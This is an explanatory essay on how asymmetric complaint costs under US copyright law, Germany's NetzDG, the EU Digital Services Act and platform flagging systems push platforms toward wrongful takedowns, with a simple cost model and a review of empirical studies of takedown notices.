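# Asymmetric Complaint Costs and How They Bias Automated Takedown Decisions

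## How does a complaint take something off a website, and what does each step cost?

Websites that carry other people's posts, videos, listings and reviews take some of them down because somebody complains, an arrangement lawyers call notice and takedown. A notice, or complaint, is a request to a platform (the service that hosts or lists the item) to remove a particular item because it is unlawful or breaks the platform's rules. The person who sends it is the complainant, and the person who published the item is the poster. The arbiter, which may be a moderator, a fixed rule, a program that matches files, or an AI model, decides between them.

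An arbiter can make a wrongful removal, which takes down an item that is lawful and within the rules, or a wrongful keep, which leaves up an item that should have been removed. How often each happens depends partly on the time, money and risk involved for each side. Complaint costs are asymmetric when requesting a removal takes a few minutes but contesting one requires documents, legal knowledge or accepting the risk of a lawsuit. Some posters will then not contest the removal, and the outcome depends on the default, which is what happens to the item when one side doesn't respond or the evidence is missing.

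### One review, from complaint to outcome

Suppose a diner in Cologne is served cold soup at a restaurant and says so in a two-star Google Maps review. Posting the review takes five minutes, and it stays up if nobody objects.

The owner objects by filling in a web form with a name, an email address, a link to the review and a reason. The reason can be short. According to Google's help page for reviewers, *Appealing a removed review in Germany*, a business can simply claim that it cannot verify the reviewer as a customer, because German courts have set a low threshold for such challenges. The owner pays no fee and needs no lawyer.

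Google now has to decide whether to remove the review. To check the complaint properly, it would have to find out whether the reviewer ate soup in a certain room on a certain evening. Leaving the review up carries a legal risk, because a platform that knowingly keeps unlawful content can become liable for it. Removing it costs almost nothing, so platforms in that position tend to remove. Jennifer Urban, Brianna Schofield and Joe Karaganis interviewed 29 online services about copyright complaints. Most of those that still reviewed notices by hand took material down even when they were unsure of the claim, according to WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a summary from Stanford.

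Google then removes the review and sends the diner a message, which notes that a removal does not necessarily mean the business has proven anything. To appeal, the diner should describe the visit (date, time, the look of the room, any witnesses) and preferably attach a receipt, a booking confirmation or a photograph. Someone who booked online and paid by card can find all this in ten minutes, but someone who walked in and paid cash may have nothing to attach. If the diner misses or ignores the message, the review stays down.

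If the diner appeals, Google reviews its decision and either restores the review or refuses. After a refusal, the diner can go to an outside dispute body, which costs little but may take three months, or to court, which costs much more than the meal did. If Google restores the review, the owner can use the same routes. Although the review was entirely true, whether it stayed up depended on whether the diner opened an email and had kept a receipt.

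### Copyright notices in the United States

Section 512 of the US copyright statute, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added in 1998, covers only copyright. Only the copyright owner or the owner's agent may send a notice, so the restaurant could use it if the diner had copied a menu photograph from the restaurant's own site into the review, but not against a photograph that the diner took, even one showing the chef.

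Section 512 provides a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a platform from money damages for its users' copyright infringement if it follows a set procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* stresses that responding to notices is voluntary, but that a platform that does not respond gives up this protection.

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* requires a notice to include a signature, the work concerned, the location of the item, contact details, a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and a statement that the notice is accurate. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the copyright owner, while the claim of infringement rests on good-faith belief. The sender needs neither a lawyer nor a copyright registration.

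When a platform receives a valid notice, it must remove the item "expeditiously", which the statute does not define in days, and promptly tell the poster. If it does both and honours any objection that follows, it is not liable to anyone for a good-faith removal, even if the item turns out to be lawful.

The poster can object to the removal by filing a counter-notice, which requires more than the original notice did. The poster must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification, give a name, address and telephone number, and consent in advance to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform sends a copy to the complainant, so the restaurateur would get the diner's home address. A complainant can also identify the poster without waiting for a counter-notice, by asking a court clerk for a subpoena to the platform. The diner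 would also have to judge whether the copying was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. Courts decide this by weighing four factors.

After receiving a counter-notice, the platform must restore the item within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant reports having gone to court for an order against the poster. To keep the item down, the complainant therefore has to pay for a federal lawsuit and, for an American work, must first pay to register the copyright. Each side in turn loses by staying silent, but the poster has to act first, and the item stays down for at least two weeks even if the complainant gives up at once. A poster who doesn't contest complaints also risks losing their account, because a platform that wants the safe harbour must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

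The duty to restore covers only material the platform hosts. When a search engine drops a link after a notice, the statute does not require it to accept a counter-notice from the page's owner.

### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, or NetzDG) covered criminal content, including incitement to hatred, insult and defamation, on social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. If the diner had complained about the soup on Facebook in 2019 and called the chef a rude name, the owner could have reported the post as an insult.

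Under the Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), a network had to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful content generally within seven days. If the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false, the network could take longer and ask the poster to comment first. It could also refer the matter to a recognised self-regulation body. It had to give both sides its decision and the reasons. However, it did not have to hear the poster before removing content, and the Act gave posters no procedure for contesting a removal. A later amending bill in the Bundestag proposed rules for settling such disputes simply and out of court, because there were none.

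The Act caps fines at €5 million, but it refers to a provision of the general law on regulatory offences that raises the cap tenfold for companies, to the usually quoted €50 million. The Act set no fine for deleting lawful posts or for a single wrong decision to keep a post. Friehe (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung am 15. Mai 2019 zum Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, a statement to parliament by the head of the Federal Office of Justice, explained that a fine required signs of systemic failure in handling complaints. The office also had to obtain a court ruling that a post was unlawful before it could rely on that.

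By 31 May 2020, the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings, dropped 583 and imposed only one fine, according to figures before the Bundestag. Drabiniok (2019) reported in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* that this fine, €2 million against Facebook, was for a faulty transparency report. Keeping a doubtful post therefore cost far less than €50 million in practice, though no network could have known that when the deadlines took effect in January 2018. Networks also had to pay to handle complaints, and a draft bill before the Bundestag put their compliance costs at €28 million a year.

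The first months of Germany's hate speech law also suggest that the effort of complaining affects how many complaints a site receives. According to NYU Stern's *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (2018), Twitter received about 265,000 complaints from January to June 2018, YouTube 215,000 and Facebook 1,704. The German justice ministry blamed Facebook's form, which was complicated and hard to find. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's users could also report posts through its ordinary tools, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to attribute to anything other than the form and its placement.

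Few of these rules are still in force. The EU's Digital Services Act made the corresponding NetzDG rules inapplicable from 17 February 2024, according to *Zu den rechtlichen Möglichkeiten in Deutschland, Zugangsbeschränkungen zu großen sozialen Netzwerken einzurichten* (2024), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Germany formally repealed the complaint procedure that May, in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), its law gazette. The main duty that remained was to name someone in Germany who can accept legal documents.

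### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content of every kind, and much of it also covers removals under a platform's own rules. Its procedure now applies to the Cologne review. Article 16 requires every hosting service to give anyone an easy electronic way to report an item (Council of the European Union, 2022). A notice should contain a reasoned explanation, the exact link, a name and email address (except for reports of child sexual abuse material) and an unsworn statement of good faith.

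Under Article 6 of the DSA, the European safe harbour, a host is not liable for illegal content if it does not know the content is illegal, or if it acts expeditiously once it knows. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent platform could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". This should protect a platform that keeps an item after a vague complaint, although German courts require more of review sites than the wording suggests. The DSA sets no deadline in hours or days, but it requires decisions to be timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective. Platforms may automate these decisions if they tell the complainant.

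The poster first becomes involved under Article 17, which requires a platform that removes or demotes an item to send the poster a statement of reasons if it has their electronic contact details. The statement must arrive no later than when the restriction takes effect and cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. The platform need not consult the poster beforehand, so here too it can remove the item before the poster has responded.

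Article 20 then gives the poster at least six months to appeal to the platform, electronically and free of charge. A complainant whose notice failed has the same right. If an appeal contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". A machine may therefore make the first decision alone, but an appeal needs a person, so in practice human review depends on somebody appealing.

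Article 21 adds certified dispute bodies outside the platform, and this procedure shifts more of the cost of a dispute onto the platform than any other described here. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and their decisions do not bind either side. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The platform cannot recover its own costs if it wins, unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith.

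Two further articles make platforms treat complainants differently according to their reliability. Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise, independence and accuracy. Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices and then suspend processing of their notices. Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises from Articles 20 to 23, so a poster on a small forum receives reasons for a removal but has no statutory appeal.

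A platform can be fined for removing too much. Under the German act that accompanies the DSA, larger companies face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for repeatedly making arbitrary decisions on notices, for failing to reverse a removal when an appeal requires it, and for deciding appeals by automated means alone. These fines matter mainly to platforms based in Germany, while Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X have their main establishments in Ireland, under the Irish regulator.

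### Platforms' own flags and automatic matching

Most complaints need no statute, because nearly every platform has a button for reporting an item under its own rules, which are often stricter than the law. NYU Stern found that even among the NetzDG complaints of early 2018, most removals were based on the companies' community standards. A flag may take only two clicks and create no obligations for the sender. The platform decides what it requires, how fast it acts and whether anyone may appeal. In the EU, however, the DSA's rules on statements of reasons and appeals also apply to these removals.

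Automatic matching removes the need for individual complaints. A rights holder supplies a reference copy of a song or film, software turns it into a digital fingerprint, and the platform compares uploads with it. YouTube's Content ID works this way, as does Audible Magic, which many other sites use. Setting up the system costs something, but each further claim costs almost nothing, while a poster who objects must still dispute each upload separately. WILMap also describes platforms that let trusted senders delete material directly, in some cases with no formal notice, no identification of the copied work, no message to the poster and no review. A poster who isn't told must notice the removal before they can contest it.

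### The costs side by side

The table sets out the rules as written, except where it notes practice. NetzDG appears in its 2017 form.

| Procedure | Cost to complain | Cost to defend | Platform's risk if it keeps the item | Platform's risk if it removes the item | Default if the poster is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512 (US copyright) | A short notice; perjury covers only the authority to act | A sworn counter-notice with home address and consent to a federal court; at least 10 business days offline | Loss of the safe harbour and possible damages | None for a good-faith removal, if it notifies the poster and honours a counter-notice | Item stays down; after a counter-notice it returns unless the complainant sues |
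| NetzDG (Germany, largely repealed 2024) | An online form, sometimes hard to find | No appeal procedure; a comment if the network asked for one, otherwise a lawsuit | Fines up to €50 million for systemic failure; one fine by May 2020, for a faulty report | No fine | The network's decision stands |
| DSA (EU) | A free electronic notice with reasons, link, name and email | A free appeal within six months, plus the effort of finding evidence; outside body free or nearly so | Loss of the exemption if the notice makes the illegality plain | Regulatory fines for arbitrary decisions or mishandled appeals; dispute-body fees | The platform's first decision stands |
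| Own flags and matching | Two clicks, or almost nothing per item once matching runs | Whatever appeal the platform offers; in the EU, the DSA appeal | Mostly commercial, unless the flag reveals something illegal | Mostly commercial; in the EU, the DSA duties | The moderator's or the software's decision stands |

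## Why do cheap complaints and costly defences lead to wrongful removals?

Under any procedure, whether a post stays online depends on whether the complainant files, whether the platform removes it, and whether the poster contests. Each decision can be sensible given what that party stands to gain or lose, and a lawful post can still end up offline permanently. A small model illustrates this, using the simplifying assumption that everyone weighs expected gains against expected costs in euros.

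### The three decisions

A complainant files if the expected gain, which is the value of removing the item multiplied by the chance that the platform removes it, exceeds the cost of filing. Suppose a restaurateur expects a review about cold soup to cost €40 in lost business, and Google grants nine complaints in ten. A complaint is then worth €36, so the restaurateur will fill in a free web form but won't pay a lawyer €100 for a letter. Whether the soup was cold affects this decision only if a false complaint is less likely to succeed or carries a significant penalty.

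The platform usually can't tell for certain whether the item is unlawful, so it has to act on a probability, P. If it keeps an unlawful item it loses L, which covers damages, fines and legal fees, weighted by the chance of having to pay them. (A 1 percent risk of a €5,000 judgment counts as €50.) If it removes a lawful item it loses V, which covers the cost of handling an appeal and whatever business leaves with an annoyed poster. The platform does better to remove when

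P × L > (1 − P) × V

and this rearranges to

P > V / (V + L).

The right-hand side is the platform's threshold. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50 percent, and the platform removes any item that is more likely unlawful than lawful. If wrongly keeping an item costs 25 times as much as wrongly removing one, the threshold drops to 1/26, or about 3.8 percent. The platform then removes an item even when it is 96 percent sure the item is lawful.

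The poster contests if the value of getting the item back, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the cost of the defence. For many posters, it doesn't. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) lists four possible reasons: the item isn't worth the effort, the poster assumes that the platform and the complainant know the law better, the poster expects the platform to stand by its decision whatever the merits, or the poster fears retaliation, such as an algorithm that quietly demotes later posts. The legal scholar Jon Penney gave 1,296 people hypothetical cases, and only 34 percent said they would contest a removal they believed to be wrong, according to a review of removal studies by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The real share is probably lower, since saying yes in a survey takes much less effort than contesting a removal.

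### Ten thousand unwelcome posts

This example uses invented figures to show the mechanism. Of 10,000 posts that somebody wants removed, 1,000 are unlawful and 9,000 are lawful. L is €50 and V is €2, so the threshold is 3.8 percent. The platform doesn't investigate individual complaints, so its P is the share of complaints that are valid. Of the posters whose lawful posts are removed, 5 percent contest the removal, and 67 percent of those win. Only the cost of filing differs between the two columns.

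| | Filing costs €100 | Filing costs €1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts complained about | 600 | 950 |
| Lawful posts complained about | 100 | 3,000 |
| Valid share of complaints | 86% | 24% |
| What the platform does | Removes all 700 | Removes all 3,950 |
| Lawful posts restored after a contest | about 3 | about 100 |
| Wrongful removals that stand | about 97 | about 2,900 |
| Unlawful posts still up | 400 | 50 |

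When a complaint costs €100 to file, people complain only about posts that hurt them badly, and in this example those are mostly unlawful, such as a fabricated accusation or a pirated film. At €1, people also complain about posts that mildly irritate them. Lawful posts outnumber unlawful ones nine to one, so about three-quarters of these complaints are wrong. The platform still removes every post complained about, because 24 percent of complaints are valid, far above its 3.8 percent threshold for removal.

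In this example, cheap filing brings down another 350 unlawful posts, and for some kinds of material that would justify many wrongful removals. But it also means that about 2,800 more lawful posts stay down, or eight for every extra unlawful one.

Few posters contest removals, which explains the size of both figures in the second-to-last row but not the gap between them. If every poster contested and 67 percent won, 33 wrongful removals would stand in the expensive case and 990 in the cheap one, still a thirtyfold difference. In this model, easier appeals reduce the harm but don't address its cause unless they also make removal more expensive for the platform or complaining less attractive.

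### What the result needs

The drop in the valid share from 86 to 24 percent depends on the assumption that unlawful posts tend to hurt their targets more than lawful ones do. If both hurt equally, the valid share would be 10 percent at any price, and cheaper filing would lead to more wrongful removals only because it brought more complaints. In some areas, lawful posts could even hurt more. A true report of food poisoning, for example, may cost a restaurant far more than a crude insult does, and the owner would pay well to have it removed.

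The result also depends on the two losses being very unequal, and moderate changes to them don't alter it. If V rises from €2 to €10, the threshold rises to 17 percent, which is still below 24 percent, so the platform removes the same 3,950 posts. It does better to leave them up only when V passes about €16. At €20, it would still grant the 700 complaints that cost €100 each to file, but it would ignore all the cheap ones, including 950 that were justified. A flood of bad complaints can therefore also hurt people with good ones.

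Lowering L also reduces removals, but with V at €2, the platform keeps removing everything until L has fallen from €50 to about €6. American law reduced L to zero for defamation. In April 1995 an unidentified person advertised T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing on an America Online bulletin board and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Within days Zeran was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. He sued America Online for being slow to take the messages down, and lost. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) held that section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a service from such claims even after it has received a complaint.

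That ruling's reasoning is close to the model. A service that is liable for publishing a message but not for removing one has "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they are defamatory. Complaints would give anyone who disliked a message "a no-cost means to create the basis for future lawsuits". Section 230 immunity takes away the incentive to remove messages on notification, but it leaves people in Zeran's position able to sue only the poster, whom they may never identify. The immunity does not extend to copyright, which is one reason American evidence on wrongful removal comes mostly from copyright notices.

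The obvious remedy is to check each item, and the model can be used to estimate what a check is worth. In the cheap case, removing every reported post without checking costs the platform €2 on each of 3,000 lawful posts, or €6,000. A check that never erred would save all of that, so it is worth about €1.50 per complaint, enough to pay a moderator on €20 an hour for four or five minutes. Suppose instead that the check is right nine times in ten, for lawful and unlawful posts alike. The platform now wrongly removes 300 posts instead of 3,000, but it also leaves up 95 unlawful ones at a cost of €50 each. Its saving falls to €650, or 16 cents per complaint, which is too little to pay for a human reviewer but may be enough for software.

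A check that is right only eight times in ten has no value to this platform. About 7 percent of the posts it cleared would still be unlawful, which is above the platform's 3.8 percent threshold for removal, so the platform would remove the cleared posts too. With a threshold this low, even a fairly good reviewer does not change the outcome.

Checks that are good enough to act on also discourage complaints against lawful posts. With the nine-in-ten check, such a complaint succeeds only one time in ten, so someone who pays €1 to file needs to gain more than €10 from the removal for filing to be worthwhile. Some of the 3,000 would no longer file.

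Some real platforms are less passive than the one in the example. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society review, whose author worked on removals at Google for years, credits many of the larger companies with a serious effort to catch mistaken and bad-faith requests. It also describes granting every request as the easiest, cheapest and safest course, and expects small companies without lawyers to take it most often. Even diligent platforms rarely know the facts behind a dispute, and more moderator time would not uncover facts such as the temperature of the soup.

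### The same game with students and mazes

Fiala and Husovec built a similar game, which 148 students at Tilburg University played for money. One player, acting as the platform, had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" represented removal and cost the other player, the poster, 4 tokens. Half of the mazes had a solution.

Each wrong "no" to a complaint added ten percentage points to the platform player's risk of losing everything earned over five rounds. With 10 tokens a round at stake, that comes to about 5 tokens on average. A wrong "yes" cost nothing unless the poster contested it, and even then the player had only a one-in-four chance of losing 1 token. Removal was therefore the better bet whenever the chance that it was right exceeded about 5 percent, and that chance was 50 percent. Contesting also lost tokens on average, since the poster paid 2 tokens for,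 at best, a one-in-four chance of getting 4 back. Players who cared only about their earnings and couldn't solve the maze should therefore always have removed, and nobody should have contested.

The students didn't go quite that far, but they moved closer to it with experience. Platform players got 28 percent of their decisions wrong in the first 15 rounds and 42 percent in the last 15, and the share of those errors that were wrongful removals rose from 59 to 72 percent. Over the same period, the share of removals that posters contested fell from 20 to 12 percent.

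In another group, posters could appeal to an outside body during the second half for a fee of 5 tokens. A poster who won got back the 4 tokens and received 8 more, at the platform player's expense. In the model, this raises both V and the poster's odds, much as Article 21 of the DSA tries to do. Posters now contested 44 percent of removals, and 75 percent of cases ended correctly, compared with 58 percent without the appeal.

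Most of that gain came from the appeals. Platform players removed less, and wrongful removals made up 19 percent of their first decisions instead of 30. But wrongful keeps made up 18 percent instead of 12, and the overall improvement in first decisions was too small to rule out chance. On the harder mazes, platform players were no more accurate (55 percent against 56). A penalty for wrongful removal can make a platform more careful without giving it the knowledge to decide more accurately.

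The experimenters programmed the appeal body never to make a mistake, which makes it look better than a real one would. No one played the complainant, so the experiment supports the model's account of how platforms and posters behave but does not test its account of how complaints are filed.

### Collateral censorship

Lawyers described the platform's side of this problem well before anyone tested it in a laboratory. They call it collateral censorship, a term the law professor Michael Meyerson coined in 1995. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) defines it as the state targeting one party, A, to control what another party, B, says.

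Balkin sees no special danger in holding a newspaper liable for what its reporters write, because the newspaper has an interest in defending their work. A platform has no such interest in a stranger's post. It can lose a few of its many users without much harm to its business, whereas repeated liability could do serious damage, so it errs on the side of removal. Balkin also compares removal by a platform to a prior restraint, the old system under which a printer needed official permission before publishing. In both cases the speaker bears the burden of inertia, because the words stay unpublished until someone allows them, which is the same default described in the previous section.

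Kreimer (2006) explains in *Censorship by Proxy* that one more customer brings an internet company very little money, and that dropping a troublesome website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer for it. Kreimer also considers risk aversion, which the simple model leaves out. A cautious company will drop a risky customer as a form of insurance even if the expected loss is no larger than the expected profit, which pushes the threshold below V/(V+L).

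Kreimer describes a striking case from Pennsylvania, which told internet providers to block about 400 web addresses that it said contained child pornography. In all but one instance, the providers complied without waiting for a court order. When one provider insisted on an order, the state's attorney general issued a press release effectively accusing it of abetting paedophiles. A federal court later found that the providers had also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites, because cutting off a whole group of sites was easier than isolating one page. The targeted material was about as harmful as any, and the providers had good reasons to comply, but nobody had an incentive to protect the innocent websites.

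In that case a state official applied the pressure, as in Balkin's definition. A private complainant can use the law to apply the same pressure. Kreimer quotes a 2005 *Forbes* article that advised companies facing hostile bloggers to find copyrighted text the blogger had copied, then threaten to sue the company hosting the blog. The host might cut the blogger off to avoid the trouble. As an alternative, the article recommended threatening to sue for defamation, while noting that the host wasn't liable for it.

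Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains why making platforms liable for posts is worse than ordinary liability, which also frightens people into silence. Courts already accept that defamation law will make some speakers hold back, and they have adjusted its rules with that in mind. Applying the same rules to a platform causes problems because it will give up sooner than the speaker would. A reviewer may want to warn others, build a reputation or take revenge, but the platform has none of these motives. The reviewer also knows what happened and may have evidence, while the platform has to guess quickly about many items at once. Advertising gives a platform a reason to want posts in general, but as Wu observes, that income hardly depends on any particular one.

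The same formula gives very different results for the reviewer and the platform, because the reviewer has a much larger V and a much better idea of P. Wu points out that the speech most affected by this difference can also be among the most valuable. A true allegation of corporate wrongdoing, for example, is risky to host, and the platform can't easily distinguish it from a false one. Wu argues that making liability depend on a complaint doesn't solve this, because it may let anyone get speech removed simply by complaining.

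Wu treats immunity as one possible response, which amounts to setting L at zero. Tushnet (2012) argues that if the law doesn't hold platforms responsible for their users' unlawful speech, it should at least consider ways to deter them from suppressing lawful speech. Such deterrents would legally increase V.

### Whether customers keep platforms honest

A platform that removes too much should lose customers. On this view, V is much larger than €2 and the law has no need to raise it. Douglas Lichtman and Eric Posner, whose work Kreimer answers at length, argued that subscribers will leave a provider that blocks things needlessly, and that a provider can charge risky users more instead of dropping them.

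Kreimer accepts that a provider that blocked all pornography, or a search engine that refused any query containing the word "sex", might well lose customers. But people at work, at college or in a library don't choose their provider. Others would have to give up an email address to leave, and they would be choosing among a few packages that also differ in price and reliability. The argument that companies could charge risky sites more instead of removing them is weaker. Google doesn't charge websites to appear in its search results, so it has no fee to raise, and Kreimer thinks it is much more likely to drop a risky site than to write and ask for money. A company that could charge more would have to set the price by category of user, so a careful dissident would pay for the careless ones.

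Wu concludes that the market may soften the problem but is unlikely to remove it. This seems right, though the size of the effect varies a good deal. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to drop links to outdated or irrelevant information about them. Fiala and Husovec note that Google disputes many of these requests, sometimes in court, and suggest that it does so because gaps make a search engine a worse product. They also note that Google has a less favourable record on copyright, so V can evidently differ between kinds of complaint within a single firm.

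Treating V as a fixed sum per item has a further problem. Losing one restaurant review does Google no measurable harm, but if every bad review in Cologne disappeared, the star ratings would be worthless and diners would stop consulting them. This loss builds up across thousands of decisions, so an arbiter who weighs each complaint separately will never see it. A company that tracks the total might set a higher threshold than the formula gives for a single item.

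All of this discipline depends on customers noticing, and Kreimer observed that the easiest way for a company to escape both liability and complaints is to suppress things without telling anyone. Platforms can now do this without removing the item. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes how a platform can lower its risk of a copyright suit by sending less traffic to material that uses other people's work without permission, even when the law allows the use. The uploader sees only a fall in visits, which could have many causes, and cannot check the ranking formula because it is a trade secret. The platform's contract also limits its liability for such decisions. For such a demotion, V is close to zero, and so is the number of posters who contest it. Even where the DSA entitles posters to a statement of reasons, those who never receive one have little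 way of knowing that they should have.

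## What do copyright notices under US law show?

If the model is right, making complaints easier to file should bring many more of them, platforms that can't check each one should grant nearly all, and posters should seldom object. Researchers can use US copyright notices to test all three predictions. Since 2002, Google has sent copies of many of the notices it receives to a public archive, now called Lumen, so researchers can compare a complaint with the page it targeted.

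Doing that by hand is slow. The best-known attempt, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), combined interviews with two samples of takedown requests sent to Google in 2013.

### What services and senders said

About half of the 29 online services that Urban and colleagues interviewed had fewer than 100 employees. The researchers also interviewed six large senders of notices, such as trade associations and the firms that rights holders hire to find copies. Nearly all wanted anonymity. Most of the services received dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and a person read them. A minority received tens of thousands or even millions, generated by software, and had responded by adopting software that removed most reported items without human review.

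The services' explanation for their caution was similar to the model's. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, whereas the sender of a false notice owes only the losses the victim can prove. Section 512(f) allows claims against senders of false notices, but the services thought them too slow and uncertain to be worth bringing. One service, which had a review board for borderline notices, described every refusal as "betting the company". Four services removed everything they received a notice about.

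Others pushed back, especially sites that depended on a loyal community of users. When a notice's target looked like fair use, staff at one of these sites asked the sender to withdraw the notice, but removed the item if the sender insisted. Some services that received few notices published rejection rates above 50 percent. In the model's terms, these services had a larger V, because their users would notice and mind wrongful removals, and they received so few notices that staff could read each one.

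Posters almost never objected. Only one respondent, service or sender, reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices had never received any. A rights holder that had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years recalled seven counter-notices. Two followed the sender's administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites (which link to shared files), whose operators knew that nobody would sue them there. A counter-notice requires a home address and consent to be sued, which evidently deters people with something to lose more than it deters pirates abroad. Several services hesitated to tell wronged users about the procedure because they feared steering them into a lawsuit against a media company.

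### Reading 1,826 requests out of 108 million

The second part of the study covered all the notices that Lumen held from May to October 2013. A single notice can list hundreds of links, so the researchers counted each link as a separate request, which gave 108 million requests in about 289,000 notices. They drew 1,826 requests at random, and law students at Berkeley compared the work named in each with the page it targeted. Software appeared to have generated every request in the sample. More than two-thirds were aimed at torrent sites or at search engines for shared files, so most of the senders were pursuing the kind of site the law was meant to address.

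In an estimated 4.2 percent of the 108 million requests, or about 4.5 million, the page plainly had nothing to do with the work. The margin of error runs from 2 to 7 million. BPI, a British music trade body, asked Google to remove a link to the film *The House of Usher* to protect songs by the singer Usher. A firm working for the broadcaster HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of *Girls*. Another request on HBO's behalf reported the 280th page of results for "real estate agent" as a copy of the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*.

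The better-known figure is 28.4 percent, the share of requests that Urban and colleagues called questionable. It includes the mismatches and several other kinds of problem, and some requests had more than one. In 15.4 percent of requests, the sender had left out or stated unclearly something the statute requires, usually by linking to a page of search results instead of a particular file, or by not saying which work was at stake. Features that might support fair use appeared in 7.3 percent, for instance because the target was a remix, a cover version or a ringtone. In 2.3 percent, the complaint seemed to concern something other than copyright, such as a trademark. Questionable requests were ones that a person should have reviewed before acting on them, and many may have been justified.

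In 26 percent of cases the targeted page was gone, and the students assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld from the archive some of the notices it had rejected. Both choices probably made the notices look more valid overall than they were.

Google also granted most of the questionable requests. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Google acted on 97.5 percent of requests. Even if every request it refused had been questionable, about nine in ten questionable requests would still have succeeded.

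A platform can make wrongful removals without being unusually afraid of lawsuits. If at least 70 percent of incoming requests are sound and the platform can't tell which, it does better to grant them all, even at the 50 percent threshold, where wrongly removing material is as bad for it as wrongly leaving it up. The wrongful removals came from a small error rate across an enormous number of requests.

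### People made more mistakes than software

The third part of the study covered Google Image Search, which received only about 33,000 requests in the same six months. Most senders were individuals and small businesses, apparently working by hand, and they targeted blogs, social media and news sites more often than pirate sites. The team read 1,732 of these requests and found 70.2 percent questionable.

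One person had sent 52.9 percent of that sample. The researchers give her the pseudonym Ella Miller. She was in a dispute in Sweden over modelling photographs of herself, and she used copyright notices mainly against forum posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. Hardly any of these complaints concerned copyright. She filed nearly a million requests across Google's services in six months, using more than 10,000 forms, so one determined person can flood a platform without belonging to an enforcement firm.

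Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8 percent, and the kinds of mistake differ from those in the Web Search sample.

| Share of requests with this problem | Web Search sample, sent by software | Image Search sample without Miller, mostly sent by people |
|---|---|---|
| Any doubt about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Vague or missing details, mostly about the work or the copy | 15.4% | 2.9% |
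| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint about something other than copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Sender may not own the copyright | A handful | 6.1% |

Notices sent by software were less precise about the subject of the complaint, while people more often misjudged whether copyright gave them any right to complain. Some people wanted a photograph of themselves removed for privacy reasons, and a French theme park wanted an image removed because it no longer matched the company's branding. About 6 percent of the requests concerned product photographs, and these were typically sent by one competitor against another.

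Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were "even worse on average" than automated ones, and that the problem with automation was that it left no time for anyone to look at the notices. Older notices, most of which people wrote individually, also had problems. In 2006 Urban and another lawyer, Laura Quilter, published a review of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005 and found serious questions about the copyright claim itself in 31 percent.

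The 2013 comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Excluding Miller's requests, six senders supplied just over half of the Image Search requests, so the 36.8 percent partly reflects their habits. Still, the human mistakes probably did more harm than the automated ones, because more than half of the Image Search requests that raised a fair-use question were aimed at news sites, whereas a mistaken request against a torrent site may harm nobody.

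Google did better on these requests than on the automated ones, removing 58.8 percent of the links. Since 70.2 percent of the requests were questionable, at least 29 percent of all the requests were both questionable and successful.

### The critics

Google paid for part of the research through a gift to the American Assembly, the Columbia University institute where Karaganis worked, and the Sloan Foundation also contributed. Neither funder saw the results before publication. A post on Nova Southeastern University's copyright blog, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, accepted that Google had not interfered but argued that the conclusions suited it. The legal recommendations did suit Google, since most would have put new burdens on senders, but the finding that Google takes down too much suited it less.

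In the post, the critic also complained that newspapers had reported a study of 108 million notices when the team had read only 1,826 requests. The newspapers were wrong, but the sample size is not a flaw, as the critic more or less concedes. A random sample of that size is accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points. The researchers were also right not to redraw the Image Search sample when Miller turned up so often. She had sent that many requests, and leaving her out would have misrepresented what Google was receiving.

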